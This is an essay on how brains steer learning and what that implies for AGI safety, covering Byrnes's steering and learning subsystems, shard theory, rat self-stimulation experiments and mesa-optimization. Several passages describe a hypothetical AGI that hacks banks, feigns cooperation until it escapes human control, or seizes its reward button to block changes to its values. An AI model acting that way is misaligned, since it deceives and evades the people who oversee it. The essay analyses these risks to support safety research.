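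None of this is decisive. Byrnes isn't sure that the wiring is random in vertebrates, and the direct evidence comes from fruit flies, where genetically identical individuals have different connections. He is confident mainly because he has assumed learning from scratch for years while trying to explain other facts about the brain, and keeps finding explanations that satisfy him. Other people can't easily check this reason. He also can't easily say how many neuroscientists agree, because few discuss the question in this form.

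Byrnes concedes that his two-subsystem picture resembles the "triune brain" theory, known for its "lizard brain," but he says neither of his subsystems is newer than the other. That theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularized in the 1960s and 1970s, held that the human brain has three layers that evolved in sequence: a reptilian core, an emotional limbic system, and finally the neocortex, the seat of reason. Neuroscientists have discarded it, and Byrnes calls it rubbish. Half a billion years ago, the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three supposed layers, and he thinks a simple hypothalamus and brainstem were already steering a simple learner. Insects may have a similar arrangement.

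According to Byrnes, evolution changed the proportions of the two parts. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 22 percent of a frog's brain, 51 percent of a chicken's, 77 percent of certain parrots', 79 percent of a chimpanzee's and 87 percent of a person's. This answer removes the false evolutionary history from the two-part picture, but it doesn't settle whether Byrnes has drawn the boundary in the right place. The best test of that is a reaction that an animal has without learning.

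### Why a mouse needs two visual systems

A mouse that sees a dark shape growing overhead runs for cover, even if it has never met a bird of prey. This helps it avoid hawks. *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* (2023) reports an experiment in which mice fled from an expanding black disc on an overhead screen in 42 of 56 trials, typically in about half a second.

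To build this reaction with the visual cortex, the genome would need instructions for connecting the neurons that respond to growing dark shapes to the circuit for running away. But if the visual cortex learns from scratch, no neurons are dedicated to those shapes at birth. The cortex gradually learns patterns in whatever the mouse sees, and one of these patterns may come to correspond to growing dark shapes. Which neurons represent it depends on the cortex's initial wiring and on what the mouse has seen, so they differ from mouse to mouse. The genome is fixed at conception, so it can't specify which neurons to connect.

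The detector therefore has to be in a part of the brain with innate wiring. Mice have a suitable part, the superior colliculus, a brainstem region that does its own visual processing. *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway* (2015) found that neurons there are essential to the mouse's defensive reactions. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, traced escape and freezing to two distinct groups of neurons in the same structure. *The neural circuits of innate fear*, a 2016 review, notes that the reaction can begin within a quarter of a second, which also fits because it leaves little time for elaborate processing.

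A mouse also needs the visual cortex, because many useful patterns, such as the smell of one particular tree (Byrnes's example), are too specific for evolution to have built in. He therefore expects each subsystem to have its own processing for each sense. In mammals, taste and smell seem to fit this pattern, as does vision. In fruit flies, odour signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which Byrnes takes to handle innate responses. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited this duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design, but Byrnes thinks an engineer building an AGI should deliberately include it.

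The mouse experiments also complicate Byrnes's argument. The 2015 study traced a path from the superior colliculus through the thalamus, a relay station, to the amygdala, and damage to the amygdala abolished the whole range of defensive reactions. *The Mouse Superior Colliculus*, a 2018 review, describes a second route that also ends in the amygdala. Byrnes puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem, which should contribute nothing useful to a reaction that the animal has never practised. He allows for minor exceptions, such as a small cluster of cells that has innate wiring despite its location, and the amygdala may contain one. His basic argument survives, since the detector itself still appears to be in the brainstem, but the anatomical division between the subsystems is less clean than his favourite example suggests.

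### How much is innate in the cortex?

The argument about the mouse depends on the cortex learning from scratch, but some neuroscientists think evolution has prepared it much more thoroughly. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow typical of their own. If two species end up equally competent, the one that is nearly competent at birth should outcompete the one that needs a month of practice.

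Zador also calculates how much wiring a genome could specify. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and can hold at most about a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ as the target of a connection takes about 37 bits, since 2³⁷ is roughly 10¹¹. A full list of connections would therefore need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

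which is around half a million times what the genome can hold. At first sight this supports Byrnes, who uses a similar argument about the granule cells of the cerebellum. But the genome need not list connections one by one. It can contain rules for making them, and Zador thinks such rules build a great deal of skill into the brain.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, showed that this is possible in an artificial network. They trained one network to recognize handwritten digits and another, the "genome", with 322 times fewer parameters, to generate the first network's connections. A digit network built from the genome was right 94 percent of the time before any training of its own, compared with 10 percent for random connections and about 98 percent after ordinary training. Even with 1,038-fold compression, it was right 79 percent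 of the time.

These compression ratios are still far from half a million, and the skill was narrow. When the researchers used the digit network as a starting point for recognizing clothes, it learned a little more slowly than a network with random connections. But the result means that the genome's small size can't by itself prove that the cortex starts out useless. It also matters for the mouse argument, because the outputs of an innate digit reader are in known places, so a genome could connect them to reactions. If the cortex came with such a bird detector, the mouse would not need a second one.

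Byrnes replies that Zador treats the brain as a whole and ignores the possibility that the cortex differs from the brainstem. This is a fair answer to Zador's examples of colts and burrows, because the brainstem might produce those behaviors. It is a less complete answer to his examples from the cortex. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, and people and other primates have a particular area of cortex for recognizing faces. Byrnes can account for the preference, because there is evidence that a mechanism in the brainstem directs newborns' attention to faces. He also accepts that large-scale wiring is innate, which could explain why the face area is in a particular place.

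The most difficult evidence for Byrnes's learning-from-scratch hypothesis came from a commenter, Jan, on *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. Jan pointed out that some neurons in the visual cortex respond only to edges at a certain angle, even in animals whose eyelids researchers had kept shut since before they could see. Byrnes asked whether this is still true without retinal waves, the spontaneous bursts of activity that sweep across the eye before it opens. Jan replied that blocking the waves badly disrupts the cortex. So the cortex may learn about edges before birth or before the eyes open, using signals that the body makes for that purpose. This explanation reconciles the evidence with the hypothesis but makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a defender can attribute almost any useful structure in a newborn's cortex to earlier learning.

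Byrnes's forecast about AI does not depend on the cortex starting from nothing. Zador himself says that the circuitry for faces is innate while the particular faces are learned. No genome contains the concepts of a mortgage, a colleague or an exam grade, yet people care intensely about such things. Even if the cortex has some innate detectors, fixed circuits must have some way to attach feelings to concepts that are learned only during a lifetime.

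### From innate reactions to learned goals

In the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher who finds Byrnes's theory promising, gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The shame comes largely from the steering subsystem, which has no representation of a scientist, admiration or a professional mistake. Its own crude sensory systems can't have detected what happened either.

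Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one belongs to the learning subsystem, probably in the striatum, and learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as goose bumps, crying or fleeing. At first it receives signals from many neurons in the cortex. When the steering subsystem produces the reaction, the assessor strengthens the inputs that helped predict it and weakens those that didn't. Eventually a thought can set off the assessor before anything has happened to the body.

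The genome can't specify which neurons will represent an admired colleague, but it can connect the output of the shame assessor to the right place in the steering subsystem, because that output always means the same thing. Only the inputs have to be learned. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, including one that estimates how rewarding a thought is overall. An explicit goal such as getting out of debt therefore grows out of innate drives and a learned understanding of what debt leads to, without an innate drive of its own.

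Laughter is one of Byrnes's most fully worked-out examples. He thinks circuits in the hypothalamus produce it when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in play fighting or tickling. Researchers have found circuits of this kind in rats. A baby laughs at peekaboo. As the child grows, the laughter assessor learns to recognize less physical mixtures of threat and safety, until the person can laugh at a joke about an awkward dinner.

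Other researchers have shown that simple innate signals can lead to complex concepts in this way. A 2012 computer model of infant learning by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, which Marblestone describes, starts with a detector for events in which one thing makes another move. A hand usually causes the movement, so the detector supplies examples from which the model learns to recognize hands. Because people tend to look at what their hands are doing, the model can then use an innate face detector to learn to tell where someone is looking, without any labelled examples of gaze.

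Marblestone had reached a related view before he took up Byrnes's work. In 2016 he proposed that evolution had equipped the brain with many specific cost functions (scores that training tries to reduce), which train different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal of its species needs. He argues that AI researchers have made great progress with network designs and learning rules but have explored training signals much less. A reward for survival or reproduction alone would come far too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution produced many earlier rewards, including some for play and exploration.

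The best evidence for this comes from animals in which researchers can see the separate signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which respond to different combinations of internal state and outside cues. Each kind signals to its own part of the mushroom body. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and it sings its current version of the song. The reward depends on a comparison inside the bird's brain, and the rules for the reward change with the situation.

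Marblestone also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, which found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is the expected result if evolution put most of its species-specific design in those regions. But a cell type that controls a hormone or a reflex would add to the count without helping to train the cortex, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from flies and songbirds. Marblestone says the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated and that testing them might take very large brain-mapping projects.

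### What engineers would have to copy

If Byrnes is right, building a brain-like AGI would require a working learning subsystem and some kind of steering subsystem, though the steering subsystem could be quite different from a person's. *Two subsystems* sorts the steering subsystem's possible ingredients into three classes.

| Ingredients | Examples | Do people have them? | Would a brain-like AGI have them by default? |
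|---|---|---|---|
| Those needed for intelligence | Curiosity; perhaps a drive to attend to speech | Yes | Yes |
| Other human drives | Sympathy, guilt, hunger, fear of spiders | Usually | No |
| Whatever else engineers add | A drive to raise a bank balance or invent a better solar cell | No | Yes |

Curiosity belongs in the top row because a learner that knows nothing has no other reason to explore. Reinforcement learning programs failed at the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* until researchers gave them a form of curiosity. Byrnes thinks an AGI might need this drive only early in training. Later it would look for information because it had learned that information helps it design solar cells. He suspects that it would also need something like a newborn's attraction to faces and voices, because a purely curious AI could spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds.

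One reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity comes from the steering subsystem or could instead result from how the cortex is organized, for example if the cortex is motivated to reduce its own prediction errors. Byrnes answered that learning to predict is different from wanting to predict. The cortex certainly adjusts its connections to predict better, but a person who wanted above all to avoid surprises would spend the day in a dark room. He agreed that signals from the cortex must feed into the reward calculation, so it is partly a matter of convention whether the connecting circuit counts as part of the cortex or the brainstem, though he thinks the brainstem usually makes more sense.

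His claim that every motive comes from the steering subsystem is therefore less precise than it sounds. If curiosity came with the cortex, engineers who copied the cortex would get that one motive without building it separately. But curiosity would not make the AI kind, so the forecast would hardly change.

### Intelligence without social instincts

The forecast depends much more on the middle row of the table. Byrnes uses "social instincts" to mean the innate drives behind sympathy, love, guilt, loyalty, jealousy and the sense of fairness. If general intelligence required these drives, every AGI would have them, and a brilliant but heartless AI would be impossible.

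Byrnes's main evidence against this is the existence of high-functioning sociopaths. He has known a couple well, and says they understood science, language and other people and could carry out elaborate plans. He adds that people with autism, people with schizophrenia and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and few negative social emotions, all have general intelligence, though their social drives differ greatly. He guesses that people with typical social instincts are slightly underrepresented among the most brilliant scientists.

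This is personal observation and a guess. Byrnes thinks these people have the same basic circuits as everyone else, set to different strengths, and he notes that sociopaths are still more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. His examples therefore show that a person can be intelligent with very little guilt or sympathy, but not that a person could become intelligent with no social drives at all. He also says that intelligence may require an attraction to faces and voices, which is arguably itself a social drive.

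Another doubt is that sociopaths learn language and science from parents and teachers, most of whom have ordinary social instincts. Their abilities therefore don't show that a society made up entirely of sociopaths would have developed either, and Byrnes defines brain-like AGI partly by what whole societies can do. This objection is weaker for an AGI that can learn from existing human culture. The forecast requires only that an individual mind can understand people and make plans without caring about anyone, and the human examples support that.

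### Why the default would be callous

Byrnes expects researchers building brain-like AGI to copy the learning subsystem and add only the few drives it needs to work, because that is the quickest way to get impressive results. Nobody yet knows how the brain implements sympathy, and researchers can build a powerful system without finding out. They will base the rest of the reward function on the task they want done. An engineer who wants an AI to make money will probably base the reward on a bank balance.

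At first this would work well, because a weak system would earn money more or less as its designers intended. A stronger one would find that it could also borrow money or break into the bank's computers, and that people might try to stop it. Escaping their control would then help it raise the balance, as would pretending to cooperate until it could escape, and its reward function would penalize neither.

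In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that a machine could learn a great deal about people without coming to care about them. He gives the example of an observer with no social drives who sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. The observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that people who wait in the queue get some. It will join the queue if it likes ice cream, but it has no wish to fit in with Ahmed and doesn't feel sorry for him if the shop runs out. Understanding Ahmed's mind better doesn't change this, just as hunters can understand an animal well and still kill it.

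Some people expect an AI to pick up cooperation as a habit. If honesty benefits the AI in 95 percent of situations, they argue, it will be honest in the other 5 percent too. Byrnes thinks they are wrongly generalizing from human psychology. Who is right depends partly on how the AI chooses its actions. A model-free learner might well carry a habit into situations where it no longer helps. A brain-like AGI would plan with a model of the world and keep learning, so it would be more likely to notice that those situations are different. Experiments have to settle how often real training produces each result.

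Byrnes gives further reasons in *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* (2026) to think that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come ultimately from the steering subsystem. If MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model and plans with it, always received a reward of 0, it would make random moves forever and never start to fight for justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and others that control aggression. Marblestone describes recent work from Catherine Dulac's Harvard laboratory that identified hypothalamic circuits in mice that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards.

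The MuZero example shows only that a system needs some reward before it will pursue anything, not what a system with a rich set of other rewards might come to value. The work on rodents is better evidence that social motives depend on specific innate circuits, because it locates those circuits. Extending it to human ideas of justice requires a further argument, which Byrnes bases on his theory of how such circuits train the cortex.

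Jeff Hawkins, a writer and AI researcher who also divides the brain in two, draws the opposite conclusion about risk. As Byrnes paraphrases him, the cortex alone has no goals and is as harmless as a map on a table. Dangerous motives such as greed, Hawkins argues, come from the older parts of the brain, which nobody needs to copy. Byrnes agrees that the cortex alone is like a map, but an AGI that does anything useful will need some kind of steering subsystem, and Hawkins says little about how to design one.

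The forecast also assumes that AGI will be brain-like. Byrnes thinks today's language models are different because they get most of their abilities by imitating human text, and he doesn't expect them to reach AGI. When pressed for a date, he says superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but that it might come earlier or later.

### Designing a reward function

On this view, the central unsolved problem is what to put in the reward function. Engineers can easily write a reward for a bank balance, because a program can read that number. They have no such number for being kind or for wanting what the people in charge would want. The AI will form these concepts itself during training, somewhere among a vast number of unlabelled patterns, and early in training it will not have them at all. The programmer is then in the same position as the mouse's genome. Byrnes points out that the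 same difficulty arose in natural selection, because no genome could attach a reward directly to the idea of having many descendants.

Unlike a genome, a programmer could look inside the trained system, find the right concept and attach the reward to it. Some researchers hope to do this with interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a network represent. Byrnes supports this work but doubts that it will be enough. Researchers may have to understand millions of concepts, some of them as hard to describe as the tricks of a charismatic salesperson. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning, so its concepts could shift after someone had identified them. If its developers kept pausing it to check, a less careful competitor might overtake them.

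The other approach is to find out how people come to care about one another. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes treats human social instincts as apparent proof that a reward function can produce an agent that isn't ruthless. The proof has limits, since people with normal social instincts are sometimes cruel, and few have ever had the power a superintelligent machine might have. But researchers can still study these instincts as a working example. In a companion post, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes urges more researchers to work on the problem.

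Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. He connects this with a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said he had become more hopeful about AI because a mother's instincts let a baby control someone far more intelligent than itself. Marblestone thinks this "wacky-sounding idea" could become a real research programme. He doesn't expect quick results, and he warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not be enough to steer a superintelligence.

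## How reward shapes what people value

A learner trained on reward may end up wanting something other than reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people who discuss reinforcement learning routinely overlook this. He argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, and that the learner mostly won't come to want reward itself. He credits the idea to conversations with Quintin Pope, a critic of the evolution analogy.

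Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one. A cleaning robot that would rather have a higher score than a clean floor is a reward optimizer, even if nothing inside it explicitly represents reward.

### The pizza and the trash robot

Turner first imagines someone who goes out for pizza with friends after work. She thinks it will be fun to see them, and she knows the pizza shop is nearby. She takes out her wallet at the till out of habit, and when the slice is in front of her, she lifts it to her mouth. The taste releases reward in her brain. Credit assignment, the process of identifying what led to the reward, then makes many of these thoughts and actions more likely in similar situations. None of them is about reward, so she becomes fonder of evenings with friends and better at getting pizza.

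She might instead have been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. That thought would get some of the credit, and if this happened often, she would increasingly do things for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that this is one way to become a wireheader, someone who acts on their own reward signal instead of on the world. But she would also have been thinking about the shop and the food, and those thoughts would share the credit.

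Turner's second example avoids the pleasant associations of the word "reward". A person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. He calls the reward a "cognition-updater" because all it does is change the robot's network. Each press strengthens whatever the network was doing at the time, such as moving the arm towards an object it had recognized as trash.

Later the robot becomes intelligent enough to understand what the button does. It can predict that pressing the button itself would make it more likely to press it again. But this gives it no reason to press, because its training has strengthened only thoughts about trash. It can also predict that it would put away less trash if it came to care about pressing buttons, so if it wants the trash put away, it won't press the button. Pope adds that the robot might still try to take control of the button to stop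 anyone from changing its values. This power-seeking could be dangerous even though the robot had no interest in reward.

The argument also depends on what the robot happens to do early in training. Suppose an untrained robot has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the button at each step. It has about a 10 percent chance of hitting it within 100,000 steps, but is almost certain to hit it within ten million. Each accidental press makes another more likely. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can predict the effects of pressing it, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby. That is harder in a long training run because the system tries so many things.

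### Things that go together with reward

A common objection is that training keeps whatever earns the most reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training equally favors wanting anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. It will score the same whether it wants reward, wants to reach the goal or wants to reach red objects. He also asks why an agent in a blue room would start by thinking about reward any more than about blue walls.

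The comparison with blue walls is convincing for one task in one room. If an agent learns many tasks in many places, the walls and the goals change, but every success still brings reward. Turner acknowledges that if an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, only the mazes strengthen its maze-solving habits, while both tasks could strengthen a habit of thinking about reward. He answers that the same training equally favors an agent that simply wants to do each task. Training could therefore produce either an agent that values reward or one that values the tasks. Turner also says he has not analysed what happens when pretraining comes before reinforcement learning, as it does in language models.

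### Why the theorems don't make people seek cocaine

Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return. Turner points out that if these proofs applied to people, a person's learning algorithm could force them to become a drug addict.

One of these algorithms, value iteration, keeps a table of the value of every state and repeatedly updates each entry to the best total available from there:

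V(s) ← max [r + γV(s′)]

The maximum is over all the actions possible in state s. Suppose staying at home brings a reward of 1 a day and γ is 0.9 per day, so that staying there forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A drug 20 days' travel away brings a single reward of 1,000, with no rewards on the way. After the first round of updates, the high value has reached only the places one day from the drug. Each further round carries it back another day's travel. After 20 rounds it reaches home, where the trip is worth 1,000 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 135. This is more than 10, so the best policy is to leave at once.

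Value iteration is guaranteed to find the best policy, but it requires a complete description of where every action leads and how much reward it brings. Some algorithms that learn from experience have a similar guarantee, but only if they keep trying every action in every state. People don't learn this way, and trying every possible action would soon kill them. If someone has never taken cocaine, their brain has received no reward from it that could strengthen the decisions that lead to taking it. They may have heard that it is extremely pleasurable, but they can also predict how it might harm their health or family, and decide not to try it because they care about those things.

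### Shard theory

In September 2022, Turner and Pope developed this view of reward into a theory of human values called shard theory. The podcast AXRP (2023) describes it as focusing on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. A shard is an influence on a person's decisions that past rewards have built up and certain situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research center where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile, which triggers a reward. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. These thoughts gradually form a shard that favors friendship in similar situations.

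A shard can begin as a simple habit and become more like a goal. *Shard Theory* (2024), which compares the theory with findings from psychology and neuroscience, gives Turner and Pope's example of a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab a juice pouch, then to move around looking for one, and eventually to work out where one might be. Several shards can be active at once and favor different plans. A child who sees both a juice pouch and a friend may have to choose between them, but doesn't need to calculate which will bring more reward.

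Pope applies the same reasoning to ice cream in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Human ancestors who ate foods high in sugar, fat and salt tended to have more descendants, so people inherited brain circuits that reward eating such foods. Eating ice cream activates these circuits, which makes a person more likely to seek it out again. Companies can make money by designing foods that activate the circuits even more strongly. Pope points out that the preference would not form if eating ice cream brought no reward. He concludes that AI developers should avoid rewarding bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions that they don't fully understand.

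If this theory is right, people's values should have a lot in common with what they have found rewarding. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope gives the example of a person who grew up with dogs and was affectionate towards them. That person probably doesn't want a future without dogs and would be very unlikely to wipe them out if given enormous power. Pope admits that this depends on the person, and that many people would harm themselves by recklessly modifying their own minds. But he thinks greater abilities alone would not make someone's values unrecognizable. By the same reasoning, an AI that came to care about people during training might still care about them after becoming much more capable.

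This is a thought experiment about a degree of power nobody has had. It also sets a low standard, since people can love dogs and still treat them badly. Breeders who are fond of pugs have bred them with faces so flat that many have trouble breathing. An AI could likewise keep caring about people, in some sense, while giving them lives they would not choose.

Shard theory also has trouble explaining values that change in many situations at once. *Shard Theory* finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make value learning less tied to particular situations. For instance, someone might read about factory farming and immediately stop eating meat everywhere, without first being rewarded for refusing it at home, in restaurants and at weddings.

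Shard theory also has to explain evidence from twin studies that political attitudes are partly heritable, even though the genome can't contain a circuit for supporting a particular party. The theory can explain this if genes affect what people find rewarding and how their brains learn. But the explanation is hard to test because nobody has yet identified a shard in the brain or specified exactly when one should form.

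### Rats that could reward themselves

The best-known evidence on wireheading comes from an accidental discovery by the psychologist James Olds in the early 1950s. Olds was using a hand-held button to give brief electric shocks through an electrode in the brain of a rat in an open field. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock, according to a memoir published by the National Academy of Sciences (2024). He and Peter Milner then let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever, and published the results as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). The rats pressed about as often as they would for natural rewards, although they received only a pulse of current, as NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains.

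Later experiments produced much higher rates. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that when a pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour after that. When the pedal stimulated certain parts of the brain, they pressed it up to 7,000 times an hour, or about twice a second. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate.

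To test whether the rats were pressing the pedal out of a compulsion caused by the small box, Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze and timed their first run each day, before they had received any current. Their average time fell from more than 100 seconds on the first day to 12 seconds on the fourth, so they had learned to seek the stimulation. In another experiment, rats had to cross a grid that gave increasingly painful shocks to their feet. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to reach brain stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours did to reach food.

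The effect depended on where the electrode was. When Olds tested 76 electrodes in an early experiment, rats sought stimulation from 36 of them, avoided it from 11 and were indifferent to the rest. Some rats also seemed to have had enough after a while. One with an electrode in the septal area, towards the front of the brain, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access for only an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had access all day.

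Drug studies later helped convince researchers that dopamine neurons play a crucial role in this behaviour, as *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) recounts. Optogenetics has since allowed researchers to stimulate only those neurons. *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* (2014) describes eight mice that rarely pressed a lever when it only turned on a light, but pressed it more and more once it also activated their dopamine neurons. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013), mice preferred a lever that stimulated these neurons to one that did nothing. When the researchers swapped the levers' functions for three of the mice, those mice changed their preference.

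Turner's theory predicts that rats will behave this way. The stimulation comes just after the rat presses the lever, so it strengthens lever-pressing, even if the rat has no concept of reward. But his definition of a reward optimizer doesn't require such a concept either. A rat that endures severe pain for brain stimulation comes close to meeting that definition. However, in the grid experiment Olds compared separate groups rather than making each rat choose between food and stimulation.

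The rat experiments show that direct access to a reward signal can come to dominate an animal's behaviour once the animal has experienced it. Turner's trash robot, however, understands what the button does before it ever presses it. A person could understand the electrode in advance too, but a rat couldn't, so the experiments don't test Turner's claim about the robot.

### People with electrodes and people with drugs

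A few people have been able to stimulate their own brains. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a patient known as B-19 who pressed a button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when staff took the device away. The stimulation was part of a now notorious attempt to change the man's homosexuality.

In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode implanted to relieve chronic pain. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the device, but soon demanded it back.

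These cases show that direct stimulation can overpower a person's other motives, at least for a time, though two patients are too few to show how common such behaviour would be. The woman's pleas to her family to keep the device from her suggest that she still had those motives. A person who wanted only reward would have no reason to ask for that, so her case fits shard theory's picture of competing values.

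Drugs provide evidence from many more people, and they affect some of the same brain circuits as the electrodes. For example, *Heroin and its metabolites* (2023) describes studies in which heroin made rats stimulate their own brains more readily. In 1994 James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler used a survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 to estimate what share of the people who had ever tried each drug had become dependent on it at some point. The figures were 32 percent for tobacco, 23 percent for heroin, 17 percent for cocaine, 15 percent for alcohol and 9 percent for cannabis.

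About five in six people who tried cocaine had not become dependent on it. This is evidence against the idea that a brain that finds a powerful reward will inevitably organize its behaviour around getting more. The evidence is limited because some of these people took the drug only once or twice, and others may have stopped because they couldn't easily get more. The rats, by contrast, had a pedal in front of them and little else to do. The minority of people who did become dependent is also large enough to matter to anyone building an AI that could reach its own reward signal.

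Supporters of shard theory also point out that almost nobody tries to get electrodes implanted for pleasure, though many people know it might be possible. But brain surgery is dangerous and expensive, and a willing surgeon would be very hard to find, so this doesn't show what people would do with a safe, cheap device.

Pope imagines a button that would give a person the maximum possible reward but also do something terrible, such as kill a beloved family member. He thinks most people would refuse to press it, because they would still act on the values they had learned before encountering it. He therefore says people are misaligned with their own reward systems. If AIs are like people in this respect, they may leave their reward signals alone, but they may also pursue goals their designers never wrote into the reward function.

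### What changes when an agent can plan

In September 2023 Turner added a note to his essay saying that it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, in which reward only adjusts the policy. Critics reply that this excludes the most important cases. People plan with models of the world, especially when a decision matters, and a highly capable AI would probably do the same. Robinson and Berridge's salt-deprived rats rushed to a lever they had learned to avoid, which shows that an animal can want something it has never found rewarding.

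The critics' main example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess and Go. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations of the game and estimates how likely each is to lead to a win. Its reward depends only on whether it wins, not by how much. In Go, it should therefore prefer a move with a 99 percent chance of winning by one point to a move with a 95 percent chance of winning by thirty. The critics conclude that the program does search for reward.

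Turner disagrees because most of AlphaZero's estimates come from a network trained on earlier games, so the whole system might be pursuing something that used to accompany winning, such as capturing pieces. The critics answer that a long enough search will reach the ends of games, where the actual results will correct the network's mistakes. They are right about unlimited search. But AlphaZero searches only through moves in the game, and none can change how the program calculates its reward. It can pursue reward only by trying to win, so its behaviour can't show whether it would prefer reward without winning.

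An agent whose model of the world included its own reward system could consider taking control of the reward button. If it chose whichever plan it expected to produce the most reward, it would have a strong reason to do so. If it judged plans by its current values, it might refuse, as a parent would refuse a plan that harmed their child. Both agents would be using models to plan, so knowing that an agent plans this way is not enough to predict what it will do.

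Critics also point out that model-free training can produce an agent that keeps track of reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two buttons, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarding button changes from time to time. A network without memory might learn to press the left button and keep pressing it after the change, until further training weakened the habit. A network that could see its recent rewards could learn the better policy of switching after several failures. It could then adapt to each change without further training. The training method would still be model-free, but the policy would use information about reward to choose a button. Experiments on trained AI models can test whether policies like this go on to seek reward for its own sake.

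Turner expects intelligent agents to want reward to some extent, though less than they want other things. In a footnote, he grants that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is the same as reward, a reward optimizer would make the same choice. But Turner says he doesn't know how the two are related in the brain, and Berridge's experiments suggest that one can occur without the other. People may also choose differently when the choice isn't about food. Many parents would rather their child were safe than enjoy a false belief that they were, even if those parents would give up the pizza for the pleasure of eating it.

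## The case for evolution as a warning

If a parent would rather have a safe child than a comforting false belief that the child is safe, the parent cares about the child. Parental love evolved because it helped parents' genes spread, yet hardly any parent cares how many copies of those genes a child carries. Some researchers treat this gap as a warning about AI. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, who made it a central argument of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

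### The argument in five steps

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the argument its technical vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score high on some objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for parameters that score well. If training finds a network that also searches through plans, there are two optimizers with two objectives, and no programmer wrote the second objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below".

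Put in these terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favored organisms by one simple criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It eventually produced human brains, which pursue goals by planning.
3. Those brains do not represent fitness or pursue it. They pursue things that used to go along with it, such as food, sex and friendship.
4. AI training also favors whatever scores well on a criterion, and it judges a network by its outputs, whatever objective lies behind them.
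5. So training may produce an AI that plans skilfully towards something other than what it was trained on, and nobody may notice until the AI meets situations that training did not include.

The last step describes inner misalignment. It could happen even if the developers wrote a perfect loss function, so it is a separate problem from choosing the right thing to reward.

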